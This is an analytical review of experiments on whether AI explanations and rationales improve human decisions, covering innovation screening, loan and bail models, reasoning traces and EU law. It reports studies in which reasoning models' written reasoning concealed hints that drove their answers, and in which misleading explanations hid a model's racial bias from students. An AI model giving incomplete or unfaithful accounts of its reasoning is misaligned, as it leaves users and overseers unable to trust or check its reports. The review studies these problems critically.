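Khanna and colleagues propose explaining recommendations either only when the AI is confident or only to less competent users. They estimate that explaining only to less competent users would be worth 43% more than explaining every recommendation, which they describe as the approach of the EU's AI Act.

This comparison contains a mistake. The gains for the selective policies are averages over only the cases or users that receive reasons, about half of the total. The others gain nothing, so the average over everyone is lower:

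| Policy | Gain where the AI gives reasons | Share with reasons | Gain over all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always explain | 3.3 points | 100% | 3.3 points |
| Explain when the AI is confident | 4.4 points | 52% | 2.3 points |
| Explain to less competent users | 4.7 points | 50% | 2.4 points |

On the paper's own figures, always explaining is the best of the three.

The paper calculates the dollar value of each gain by multiplying it by 500 million AI-assisted diagnoses a year and $11,000 per error. For a gain of 3.3 points, this comes to about $181.5 billion, a hundred times the published $1.82 billion. Neither figure means much, because the calculation applies the results of one experiment with students to diagnoses worldwide and counts every point of probability as an avoided error, even when a student only became more certain.

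Withholding reasons when the AI is unsure could still make sense if its confidence showed when it was likely to be wrong, but in this experiment it hardly did. The AI was right in 74.4% of the cases in which it was confident, which implies about 72% in the rest. Both figures are above break-even on either measure of accuracy, so reasons would be expected to help whether or not the AI was confident.

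The earlier draft gave very different figures for the same rule. The AI was confident in 45% of cases and right in 91% of those, which would make it right in about 59% of the others. Reasons would still help in those other cases if the break-even accuracy is 44%, but would do slightly more harm than good if it is 61%. The case for the policy therefore depends on how well a system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and on how much harm comes from being certain and wrong.

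If reasons appeared only with confident advice, users could also come to see them as a sign that the advice was safe, and follow the AI's confident mistakes even more readily. The experiment didn't test this, because each student saw reasons either every time or never.

Users also still see the advice when a system withholds its reasons, and wrong advice did most of its harm even without reasons. A system could withhold its recommendation too when it is unsure. But that would help only when the AI is less likely than its user to be right, and these students started with the right answer only about half the time.

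## Language-model rationales in the screening of innovation proposals

Unlike Khanna's prescribing scenarios, which each had one correct option, the choice of which new ventures deserve a closer look has no known right answer. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) tested whether written reasons help with this kind of judgment. They worked with MIT Solve, an organisation at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that funds ventures with a social purpose, and used 48 of the 531 proposals submitted to its 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge.

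Screeners decided whether each proposal should go on to external judges. A proposal had to meet five criteria. Three were factual: the product had to be at least a prototype, address the challenge question and use technology. The other two, which MIT Solve's screeners regarded as matters of opinion, were whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to be worth an external reviewer's time.

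GPT-4 assessed each proposal on each criterion, guided by examples of the previous year's decisions, and wrote a rationale of about 200 words. Screeners worked without AI, with GPT-4's recommendation alone, or with the recommendation and its rationale. Each screener worked under two of these conditions. An on-screen timer counted down two and a half minutes for each proposal.

Only 72 of the 228 screeners were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or other affiliates. The rest were 113 undergraduate business students and 43 people from a leadership programme for students and recent graduates. But Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a consultancy's summary of the research, describes all 228 as experienced evaluators.

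### Rationales mattered most when the AI rejected on a matter of opinion

The table combines averages from the paper with rates calculated from its regression results. In the group without AI, agreement means only that people's decisions happened to match GPT-4's.

| | No AI | Recommendation alone | Recommendation with rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI overall | 54% | 73% | 75% |
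| Agreed when it passed a proposal | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| Agreed when it rejected on a factual criterion | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Agreed when it rejected on a matter of opinion | 24% | 44% | 56% |
| Proposals passed | 68% | 62% | 57% |

Most of the increase in agreement came from the recommendation itself. Adding a rationale raised overall agreement by only 2 points, because the rationale made no clear difference when GPT-4 passed a proposal or rejected it on a factual criterion. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on a matter of opinion, the rationale raised agreement by about 12 points (p = 0.006).

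Part of this contrast may arise because agreement had more room to rise for rejections based on opinion. Screeners who saw only a recommendation agreed with 44% of those rejections, compared with 82% of the factual rejections and 88% of the passes.

The overall effect of the AI's help did not differ significantly between the 72 experts and the other screeners. But Lane and colleagues counted people as experts if they were affiliated with MIT Solve, regardless of what they knew about health care or new ventures, so this result is weaker evidence about the value of expertise than the skin study's comparison of physicians and medical students.

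Among screeners who were given rationales, those who clicked the mouse more while judging a proposal were more likely to pass it after GPT-4 had rejected it on a factual criterion. They may have looked for evidence and found that the AI was wrong, or they may have disagreed from the start and searched for support. The researchers didn't control how much people clicked, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

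### Fewer weak proposals passed, but more good ones rejected

Following GPT-4 meant rejecting more proposals, partly because the researchers counted a criterion as met only if GPT-4 gave it a score of at least 75%. They set this threshold because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the submissions. With it, GPT-4 rejected 28 of the 48. People without AI passed 68%, more than the organisation could handle, so some extra rejections were welcome, but whether they were correct depends on the quality of the proposals.

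When Lane and colleagues compared the screeners' choices with external judges' ratings, screeners who saw only the recommendation had selected better proposals than either of the other groups. An early summary, Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Future of Decision-Making*, called the rationales "particularly effective" because screeners followed them more often, but this equates compliance with success.

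Later versions of the research disagree on whether screeners who saw rationales with the AI's recommendations did better than screeners without AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), a conference paper by the same team, reports that both groups with AI did better than people without it. In *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, the journalist Heather Wright (2026) quotes a newer version in which recommendations alone improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. In all three versions, rationales brought no improvement over recommendations alone.

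The newer version used four experts' judgments as its benchmark. According to Okoone, rationales reduced false passes (proposals that screeners advanced but the experts would have rejected) but "substantially" increased false rejections (the reverse).

Okoone gives no error rates, but the pass rates in the first version allow a rough estimate of the possible harm. Adding rationales lowered the pass rate from 62% to 57%, and this 5-point drop is the fall in false passes plus the rise in false rejections. If each accounted for 2.5 points, accuracy would stay the same. So if rationales made decisions worse than the recommendation alone did, false rejections must have risen by more than 2.5 points. Over all 531 submissions, that would mean more than 13 additional good proposals rejected.

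The agreement rates imply that GPT-4 rejected only about 17 of the 48 proposals on matters of opinion, so a few disputed cases could change the ranking of the three groups. The evidence that rationales made people follow such rejections is stronger than the evidence about quality, because it comes from many screeners' decisions about each proposal.

The two errors also have different consequences. A false pass takes up an external reviewer's time, but the reviewer can still reject the proposal, whereas a false rejection eliminates the proposal. A funder looking for unusual ideas may accept several false passes to avoid one false rejection, while a bank checking for fraud may prefer an AI that makes its staff more suspicious.

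### Why a reader can't check an opinion

If GPT-4 rejects a proposal because it has no prototype, the screener can search the application for one, and a photograph of a working device would show that GPT-4 was wrong. But suppose GPT-4 rejects it because the team "has not shown a clear path to reaching more patients". The screener may find that this is true, but it may also be true of most early-stage ventures, including ones that later succeed. The screener can verify the weakness without learning whether it is a good reason to reject the proposal, just as lay people could see that a mole was asymmetrical without knowing how much that mattered.

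The same proposal usually offers material for the opposite conclusion. A rationale for passing it could mention an experienced team and a serious unmet need, and these points might be equally true. An argument for the wrong decision can therefore consist entirely of true statements, whereas in the maze experiments a path to the wrong exit had to go through a wall. Readers have nothing to test the argument against, so they can judge only how convincing it is.

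Experience may not help much either, because screeners get one-sided feedback. External judges may tell them when they have passed a weak proposal, but usually nobody finds out what a strong proposal they rejected would have become. Screeners could therefore follow an AI's mistaken rejections for years without seeing any sign of a problem.

An explanation may reassure readers even when it contains nothing useful. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), explanations of a model's predictions raised readers' confidence, and text with no useful content raised it just as much. The readers were language models, so the study only suggests how people might respond.

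### Asking for more persuasive rationales

If readers judge a rationale by how convincing it sounds, more persuasive rationales should lead them to follow the AI more often. Marusich and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o's predictions about students and incomes. They expected reliance to rise and accuracy to fall as the rationales went from neutral to persuasive to extremely persuasive.

Only the neutral rationales significantly increased reliance compared with the prediction alone (p = 0.03). The persuasive ones came close to significance (p < 0.09), and the effect was weaker still for the extremely persuasive ones, whose exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off. A plain, reasonable tone may be more persuasive than an openly persuasive one, so the persuasiveness weight in Khanna's model would not necessarily rise with more forceful wording.

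People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. When people also saw rationales, their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones, which suggests that they became less able to tell the two apart. Marusich and colleagues had not planned this analysis and give no significance test for it.

Finding no change in accuracy is weak evidence by itself. If the AI is right 70% of the time and people become 5 percentage points more likely to follow it in every case, accuracy rises by 2 points. An experiment with 80 people for each kind of display could easily miss a change that small.

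Other results suggested that persuasive text did not help. People took longest to decide when they read the extremely persuasive rationales, even though timing began only once the full text was on the screen. About 23% of those who read either kind of persuasive rationale scored higher than the AI, compared with about 31% of those who saw a neutral rationale or none, though this difference could be due to chance.

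These participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, but 26 rounds of this feedback, including practice, did not make the rationales useful. Berger and colleagues had suggested that explanations help when people get such feedback, and the rationales might still become useful with longer experience.

### Arguments for and against an answer

A rationale that argues only for the AI's answer leaves readers to think of the objections themselves. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested what happens when the AI supplies the objections too. They asked high-school graduates to judge answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but could seldom solve the problem, a position similar to the screeners'.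 Unlike the proposals, the problems had definite answers, so the researchers could count mistakes exactly.

Each person judged eight answers, four of them wrong, from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. One group saw only the answer, and the others also saw either the trace, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. Each group had 25 people, who earned a bonus for correct judgments.

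| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | Share of accepted answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

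Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust, but every explanation reduced false trust as they define it (last column). Only the one-sided argument increased overreliance by the usual measure (third column). The reasoning trace did not change how often people accepted wrong answers, but it made them much more willing to accept right ones.

Arguments for and against reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, and also increased acceptance of right ones. This fits the LSAT study in which rationales covering every option helped students. But the improvement on wrong answers amounts to about seven of the roughly 100 that each group judged, which could easily be due to chance.

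The ranking also depends on the AI's accuracy, which the researchers set at 50%. If people accepted answers at the same rates when the AI was right 80% of the time, they would judge about 69% of its answers correctly with the trace, 68% with the one-sided argument and 65% with arguments for and against. Accepting every answer would give a higher score, 80%, than any of these. Two-sided arguments are more useful when mistakes are common or when accepting a wrong answer is especially harmful.

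Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a related role for language models in open-ended decisions, in which different models argue for different views and a person decides. Someone screening an innovation proposal would then at least see that a fluent case can be made on both sides, but would still have to judge which case is stronger.

### When the model leaves out its real reason

Palod and colleagues also asked people whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. People said yes most often for the one-sided arguments (83%, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces), although the arguments had the least connection to R1's actual process. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote them after R1 had answered.

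A reasoning trace comes before the answer and can influence it, but it may omit other things that influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by giving models multiple-choice questions twice, once as usual and once with a hint in the prompt. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. Another told the model that it had gained unauthorised access to the system and then gave it the answer.

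If a model chose a different answer without the hint and the hinted answer with it, the hint had very probably caused the change. The researchers checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint in these cases. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length and detail are not signs that an explanation is complete.

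These models are now old, and the hints let them answer without working the problem out. A model that needs many written steps to reach an answer may be less able to leave out what matters. The test still shows that a model can write a full and sensible argument for an answer it chose for another reason.

A reader can't tell from a rationale alone whether it omits something that influenced the recommendation. Suppose a model favours proposals described as "AI-powered", but its rationale for recommending one cites only the strong team and large market. Both points may be true and relevant. To detect the omission, the reader would need to know what the model would have recommended without the word "AI-powered", which a single rationale doesn't show. The Anthropic researchers could identify omissions only because they had planted the hints and asked each question with and without them. Palod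 and colleagues cite a study in which people who saw one explanation at a time trusted responses with unfaithful explanations as much as those with genuine ones.

The rationales in the innovation experiment have a similar limitation. GPT-4 wrote its reasoning before giving a score, so the text could affect the score. But Lane and colleagues warn that the reasoning was not a record of how the model decided. Another run could also give the same proposal a different score and rationale, they warn, but a screener sees the output of only one run.

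Omissions from a model's rationale matter less when the user can verify the answer, as with a path through a maze. When the user can't, the stated reasons are all they have to judge it by. Those reasons may still be worth considering as arguments about the proposal, but they don't show whether the model used sensible criteria.

Someone who can run the model repeatedly can check an explanation better than someone who only reads it. *Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) proposes two tests for the factors that an explanation names, and applies them to a model that matches clients with financial advisers and one that judges whether prompts are harmful. Suppose the first model recommends an adviser and its explanation names the adviser's experience with pensions. The necessity test changes that experience and checks whether the recommendation changes. The sufficiency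 test keeps it, removes the other information that can be changed, and checks whether the recommendation stays the same.

Failing the first test suggests that the named factor did not influence the recommendation, unless another factor was enough to produce the same result. Failing the second suggests that the explanation left something out, but does not show what. Neither test requires access to the model's inner workings, so an organisation like MIT Solve could run both on a sample of old proposals before showing rationales to its screeners. The screeners could not run the tests themselves because they have two and a half minutes for each proposal.

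## Whether explanations expose bias in bail, hiring and lending models

The people screening innovation proposals couldn't tell whether GPT-4's rationales left something out. An omission matters more when it hides a factor the model shouldn't use, such as race. If explanations revealed such factors, users could reject an unfair model or overrule its unfair recommendations.

*How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed how easily explanations can hide a model's biases. US judges decide whether defendants can go free until their trial, and a model can advise them by predicting who will flee or commit another crime. The researchers gave 47 law students a list of 37 facts about defendants and asked which ones such a model should use. The students most wanted it to leave out race and gender, and to include earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court.

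The researchers then built a model that did the opposite. One of its rules classed Black men who paid no rent as risky. As explanations, they wrote three simpler sets of rules that closely reproduced the model's outputs. In the main test, 41 students each saw either the model's own rules or one of the explanations, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Race and gender included | Jail and court history included | Match with the model's outputs | Would trust the model |
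|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row covers only about ten students, so the percentages are rough, but chance is unlikely to explain such large differences. In their written reasons, the students also focused mainly on whether they saw race and gender in the rules. A warning that the explanations showed only correlations did not stop them from trusting the model.

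Lakkaraju and Bastani use "fidelity" to mean how closely an explanation matches the model's outputs. An explanation can have high fidelity without being faithful, because it can reproduce those outputs from factors the model did not use.

Six more students used a tool that let them ask for different explanations, such as how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that such a tool works, but it let them ask about race directly, which the students given a single misleading explanation could not do.

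### How a permitted factor can stand in for a forbidden one

Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match every output of a model and still be based on the wrong factor. In their proof, two factors, one forbidden and one permitted, always have the same value. If the model uses the forbidden factor, an explanation based on the permitted one still matches every output.

Real factors, such as where someone lives, seldom match group membership perfectly, but a close match is enough for a model to produce similar decisions. Suppose that people in a town apply for loans, and that group A lives mostly in the north and group B mostly in the south. One model rejects everyone in group B. Another rejects everyone from the south, and so rejects most of group B without using group membership.

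| Applicants | Number | Model that uses group | Model that uses district |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, north | 95 | Approves | Approves |
| Group A, south | 5 | Approves | Rejects |
| Group B, north | 5 | Rejects | Approves |
| Group B, south | 95 | Rejects | Rejects |

The explanation "Rejects applicants from the south" would describe the first model correctly in 190 of 200 cases, even though that model doesn't use addresses. A loan officer given this explanation would rarely see a case that contradicted it. Someone who could run the model could find the real factor by changing an applicant's group but not their district, as in the necessity test that Pawar and colleagues proposed.

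The same explanation is faithful for the second model, which doesn't use group but approves 95% of group A and 5% of group B. If people in the south repay their loans as often as people in the north, the model turns away many good borrowers, nearly all from group B. The explanation of a single rejection can't show this because it contains neither the approval rates nor the repayment rates. Somebody has to compare the results for the two groups, which requires a record of each person's group.

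### Professors, teachers and gendered words

Explanations did not protect clinicians from the deliberately biased model in Jabbour's experiment. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2022) examined what people do when an explanation points to gender. In the study, 600 online participants read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher. Recruiters who search for candidates online make similar judgments.

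Everyone saw the same AI recommendations. A third of the participants saw them without any highlighted words. Another third saw highlights from a model that used task-relevant words, such as "faculty" and "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights from a model that used words associated with gender, such as "she", "husband" and "engineering". The researchers had chosen biographies on which the two models agreed, so the recommendations were equally fair or unfair whichever words people saw.

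Six of the 14 recommendations were wrong, and all six followed a stereotype. The AI labelled three women professors as teachers and three men teachers as professors.

| | No highlights | Task-relevant words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Perceived fairness of the AI (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |

Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that people who saw gendered words thought the AI less fair and overrode it 4.5 percentage points more often than people who saw task-relevant words. But they were no better at picking out the wrong recommendations, and the differences in accuracy were not significant. When the AI called a woman a teacher, they became more likely to overrule it whether or not she was one.

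Highlighting task-relevant words had roughly the opposite effect. People who saw these highlights corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes about men than people who saw none. The words looked like sensible reasons, but the recommendations they supported were wrong just as often.

Perceived fairness was related to how often people overrode the AI, but not to how well they did so. People who gave the AI the lowest fairness rating overrode 52% of its recommendations, while those who gave it the highest overrode 31%. An explanation that highlights "she" gives people a good reason to distrust a recommendation, but it doesn't tell them what the woman's job is.

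Gendered highlights made the errors more equal between women and men. Without highlights, people mistook 41.3% of the women professors and 21.9% of the men professors for teachers. With gendered highlights, this gap shrank from about 19 points to 9.7, because people made the mistake less often about women and more often about men. With task-relevant highlights, the gap grew.

A gap like this can shrink without anyone recognising a mistake. Someone who accepted all 14 recommendations would mistake three of the four women professors for teachers and none of the three men, a gap of 75 points. If they instead tossed a coin to decide whether to accept each of the 12 recommendations that fitted the stereotype, and accepted the other two, they would mistake an average of 37.5% of the women professors and 50% of the men, a gap of 12.5 points. They would still get eight biographies right on average,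 the same as the AI.

Women professors would be better off because fewer of them would miss suitable job offers. But more men would, so whether this is an improvement depends on how much one values equal error rates for their own sake. Overriding the AI's stereotypical recommendations did not reduce accuracy here because half of them were wrong. If an AI's stereotypical recommendations were mostly right, the same suspicion would lead to more mistakes.

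### A parole experiment with unequal numbers of decisions

Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, report a better result with explanations about bias itself. Their 48 participants decided whether to grant parole from profiles based on real criminal records. Each participant made these decisions alone, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers measured how much each participant's accuracy differed between Black and white candidates, regardless of which group the participant judged more accurately.

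The average gap was smallest with the charts. But people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with charts, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer decisions. The last column shows the estimated average gap for people who have no bias and are right 60% of the time, about the participants' accuracy.

| | Decisions per person | Measured gap (points) | Gap expected by chance (points) |
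|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 8 | 26.6 | 27 |
| With recommendations | 16 | 16.7 | 20 |
| With recommendations and charts | 32 | 11.1 | 14 |

Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study showed no significant effect from giving people unequal numbers of decisions under each condition, but these estimates suggest that this imbalance could account for the whole improvement. The charts also contained randomly generated figures, so they could not have helped anyone identify a wrong recommendation. Using equal numbers of decisions would make the test fairer.

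### Loan officers who preferred not to know

Participants in these experiments saw explanations whether they wanted them or not. *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) also let people choose whether to see them. The study had 2,512 participants, according to *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026). They acted as loan officers for a private US lender, with real $10,000 loans at stake. They considered pairs of unemployed borrowers, and in each pair the AI gave one borrower less than a 10% chance of defaulting and the other more than 90%. Participants could follow the AI and favour the lower-risk borrower, or override it and treat the two equally.

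People were more likely to override the AI when an explanation revealed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. Altiorem's *Preference for explainable AI*, a summary of the research, reports an increase of 7.4 percentage points, or 40.6%. These figures imply that overrides rose from about 18% to 26%, so most people who learned of the penalty still followed the AI.

Those who overrode the AI were probably objecting to how it reached its prediction, rather than correcting a mistake. Nothing in the explanation showed that the high-risk borrower would repay, and Chan describes the AI's recommendation as the one that maximised profit. Because Chan made sure that these explanations mentioned race and gender, the experiment shows what people do about bias they can see, but not whether an ordinary explanation would let them see it.

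According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants looked at the AI's risk scores when given the choice, but only about 45% looked at the explanation. Some participants received a fixed bonus of 50 cents, and others received a dollar if the loan was repaid. The second group was more likely to look at the risk scores, but also 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

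This difference almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced race and gender, so laziness doesn't explain it. The registered plan, *Preference for Explainable AI Experiment* (Chan, 2025), gives the example of whether a borrower's phone number was odd or even. People apparently avoided explanations that might make it uncomfortable to follow a profitable recommendation. Making explanations easier to check, as the maze experiments suggested, won't help users who would rather not know what they contain.

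The two bonuses differed in size as well as in what they depended on, so the link to repayment may not be the only cause. Professional loan officers have supervisors and legal duties, which could make them more willing to look at explanations, or give them more to lose if they learn that a model is biased.

A second experiment found that people undervalue explanations even when fairness isn't at stake. The AI rated a borrower as high risk, possibly because of a two-year employment gap. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then found out that the borrower had spent it studying full time for a professional certificate.

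This lowered the amount people would pay for the explanation by 25.6%, when it should have made the explanation more valuable. If the gap was behind the rating, they now had a reason to doubt the rating, like the car buyer who knew about the new engine. When the researchers guided people through this reasoning, the amount rose by 23.7%.

### What European law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, including many that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Articles 13 and 14 concern the organisations and people who use these systems.

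Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy and limitations and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Performance figures for each group could reveal the problem with the loan model that rejected everyone from the south, while a faithful explanation of one rejection could not reveal it.

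Article 14 requires human oversight by people who can understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and decide not to follow it. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough. Skitka's students often followed the automated aid's wrong instructions even though they knew their gauges were more reliable.

Neither article requires a written reason with every recommendation. Khanna and colleagues, however, described always giving one as the Act's approach when they compared it with explaining selectively.

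Article 86 lets a person ask an organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation when it uses one of the listed high-risk systems to make a decision that has legal or similarly serious consequences for them. The explanation has to cover the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The person must consider that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, and the article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

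As of December 2026, the main duties for high-risk systems are not yet in force. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that a new regulation postponed them by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, for uses such as hiring and credit. The deadline for high-risk AI built into regulated products is August 2028. The postponement applies to Articles 13 and 14. It is less clear whether it also applies to Article 86, which belongs to a separate chapter and was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Raposo (2026), who considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only provide more time.

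### Explanations for the person affected

People in the EU already have a right to an explanation of some automated decisions under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. The EU's Court of Justice clarified this right on 27 February 2025 in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a legal blog post, notes that her credit score was in fact good.

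According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company that assesses a customer's credit automatically must explain, in a way she can understand, which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but it may be appropriate to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If the company objects that this would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or the supervisory authority, which weighs the secrets against the customer's right to know.

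The company must also describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". A set of rules that reproduced 98% of a model's outputs but used different factors, like the set that persuaded the law students, would not meet this standard.

The experiments on explanations mostly measure whether the person deciding makes better decisions. But a customer who has been refused needs to understand the refusal well enough to challenge it. She may know that the company has an old address or has confused her with someone else, which its staff can't see. She also has a strong reason to read the explanation, unlike a loan officer whose bonus depends on repayment. Evidence that explanations don't help loan officers spot mistakes is therefore weak evidence about whether they help customers.

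Explanations may still fail customers in other ways. Suppose the town's lender tells a rejected applicant that an address in the north would have changed the result. This could be true, and it would help her if the lender had her address wrong. But she wouldn't learn that the model rejects 95% of her group, because she sees only her own case. She might even drop a justified complaint because the explanation sounds plausible. To find out how often explanations help or discourage applicants, researchers could put errors into some applicants' data, explain the refusals to half of the applicants, and count how many errors each half finds and gets corrected.

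## Designs that make users judge for themselves

The loan officers in Chan's experiment often preferred not to look at an explanation, and even users who do look may only glance at it and rely on their general impression of the AI. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) therefore tested "cognitive forcing", which means presenting advice in a way that pushes people to think about the case themselves. The idea comes from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose.

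Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with a similar-tasting one that had few. They chose each from a list of about ten. A simulated AI found the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the other cases, it overlooked that ingredient and suggested replacing one that already had few carbohydrates. It also listed the ingredients it had recognised, so an attentive user could notice that the rice, for example, was missing.

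Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, in some cases with a confidence figure. Others used one of three cognitive forcing designs:

- On demand: they saw the suggestion and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- Update: they answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- Wait: they saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image, and then the suggestion.

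The analysis covered 199 online workers, each of whom tried two of the designs or worked without AI for part of the session. The table shows how often they found the right ingredient. The last row is an estimate based on the other two rows and the fact that the AI was wrong about a quarter of the meals.

| Right ingredient found | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
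| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right (estimate) | 40% | 72% | 67% |

Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on meals the AI got wrong than they would have without the AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, apparently because people also followed less of the AI's good advice. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show whether answering first works better than waiting.

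If cognitive forcing raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right, then by the net-effect formula the two effects cancel out when the AI is about 79% accurate. If the AI were 90% accurate and these effects stayed the same, cognitive forcing would lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points.

### Who gained, and who objected

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least. Participants found the cognitive forcing designs significantly more complex, and those who liked and trusted a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But the average differences in how much people liked the designs were small. On a five-point scale, participants rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with cognitive forcing and 3.78 with immediate explanations, a difference that could be due to chance.

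The researchers also measured "need for cognition", or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split the participants at the median score.

| When the AI was wrong | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found, high need for cognition | 8% | 29% |
| Right ingredient found, low need for cognition | 9% | 26% |
| Best replacement also chosen, high need for cognition | 2% | 11% |
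| Best replacement also chosen, low need for cognition | 3% | 6% |

People who enjoy effortful thinking gained more from cognitive forcing than people who enjoy it less, but the two groups gained almost equally on finding the ingredient. The improvement was significant for one group and not the other only on the full task, and the paper reports no test of whether the gains differed between groups. It is therefore plausible but not well established that cognitive forcing widens the gap between users.

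People with a high need for cognition gained most from the cognitive forcing designs, but they trusted them less than the other kind of design and were less keen to use them. The other participants rated both kinds about equally. If a company let its users switch the pause off, the people who benefit most from it might be the first to do so.

### A first guess is not enough

The students in the prescribing experiment all gave their own judgment before seeing any advice, but wrong advice still made their decisions much worse. In the skin study, judging first made little difference to final accuracy.

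A first guess gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but no way to tell which is right. A student who leans towards one drug and then reads a fluent argument for another may not know enough to choose between them. A first guess probably helps most when people can check which answer is right, for example by looking at the plate again.

Answering before seeing an AI's advice can also make people stick to their own view. *Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) cites studies in which radiologists who judged first were less likely to use the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate than they were.

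Not every kind of participation makes people more careful. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used a language-model assistant for everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before answering. Two of the three answers each person received broke a requirement stated in the task.

People who had answered the assistant's questions spent less time reviewing its answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including faulty ones. They were especially likely to miss a fault in a part of the decision they had been asked about. Suppose a user needs a lock installed within a week. The assistant asks whether they want a professional installer, then recommends one who can't come until later. The recommendation matches the user's preference but misses the deadline, and the user may feel understood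 and stop checking.

When the assistant had asked people about their preferences, its answers also matched those preferences better, which may explain part of the higher acceptance. But the questions were about what people wanted and didn't require them to judge whether an answer was right.

### Evidence for and against each option

Cognitive forcing still ends by showing the user one recommendation and the reasons for it. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes "evaluative AI", in which the system doesn't have to recommend anything. The user picks a possible answer, and the system shows the evidence for and against it.

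In Miller's example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions. The system highlights the three most likely. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then look at the evidence for and against melanoma.

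Miller bases the proposal on research into how experts decide. In one study of trainee anaesthetists, those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The best trainees quickly formed an idea and then looked for evidence against it. A system that gives reasons only for its own recommendation doesn't help users find such evidence.

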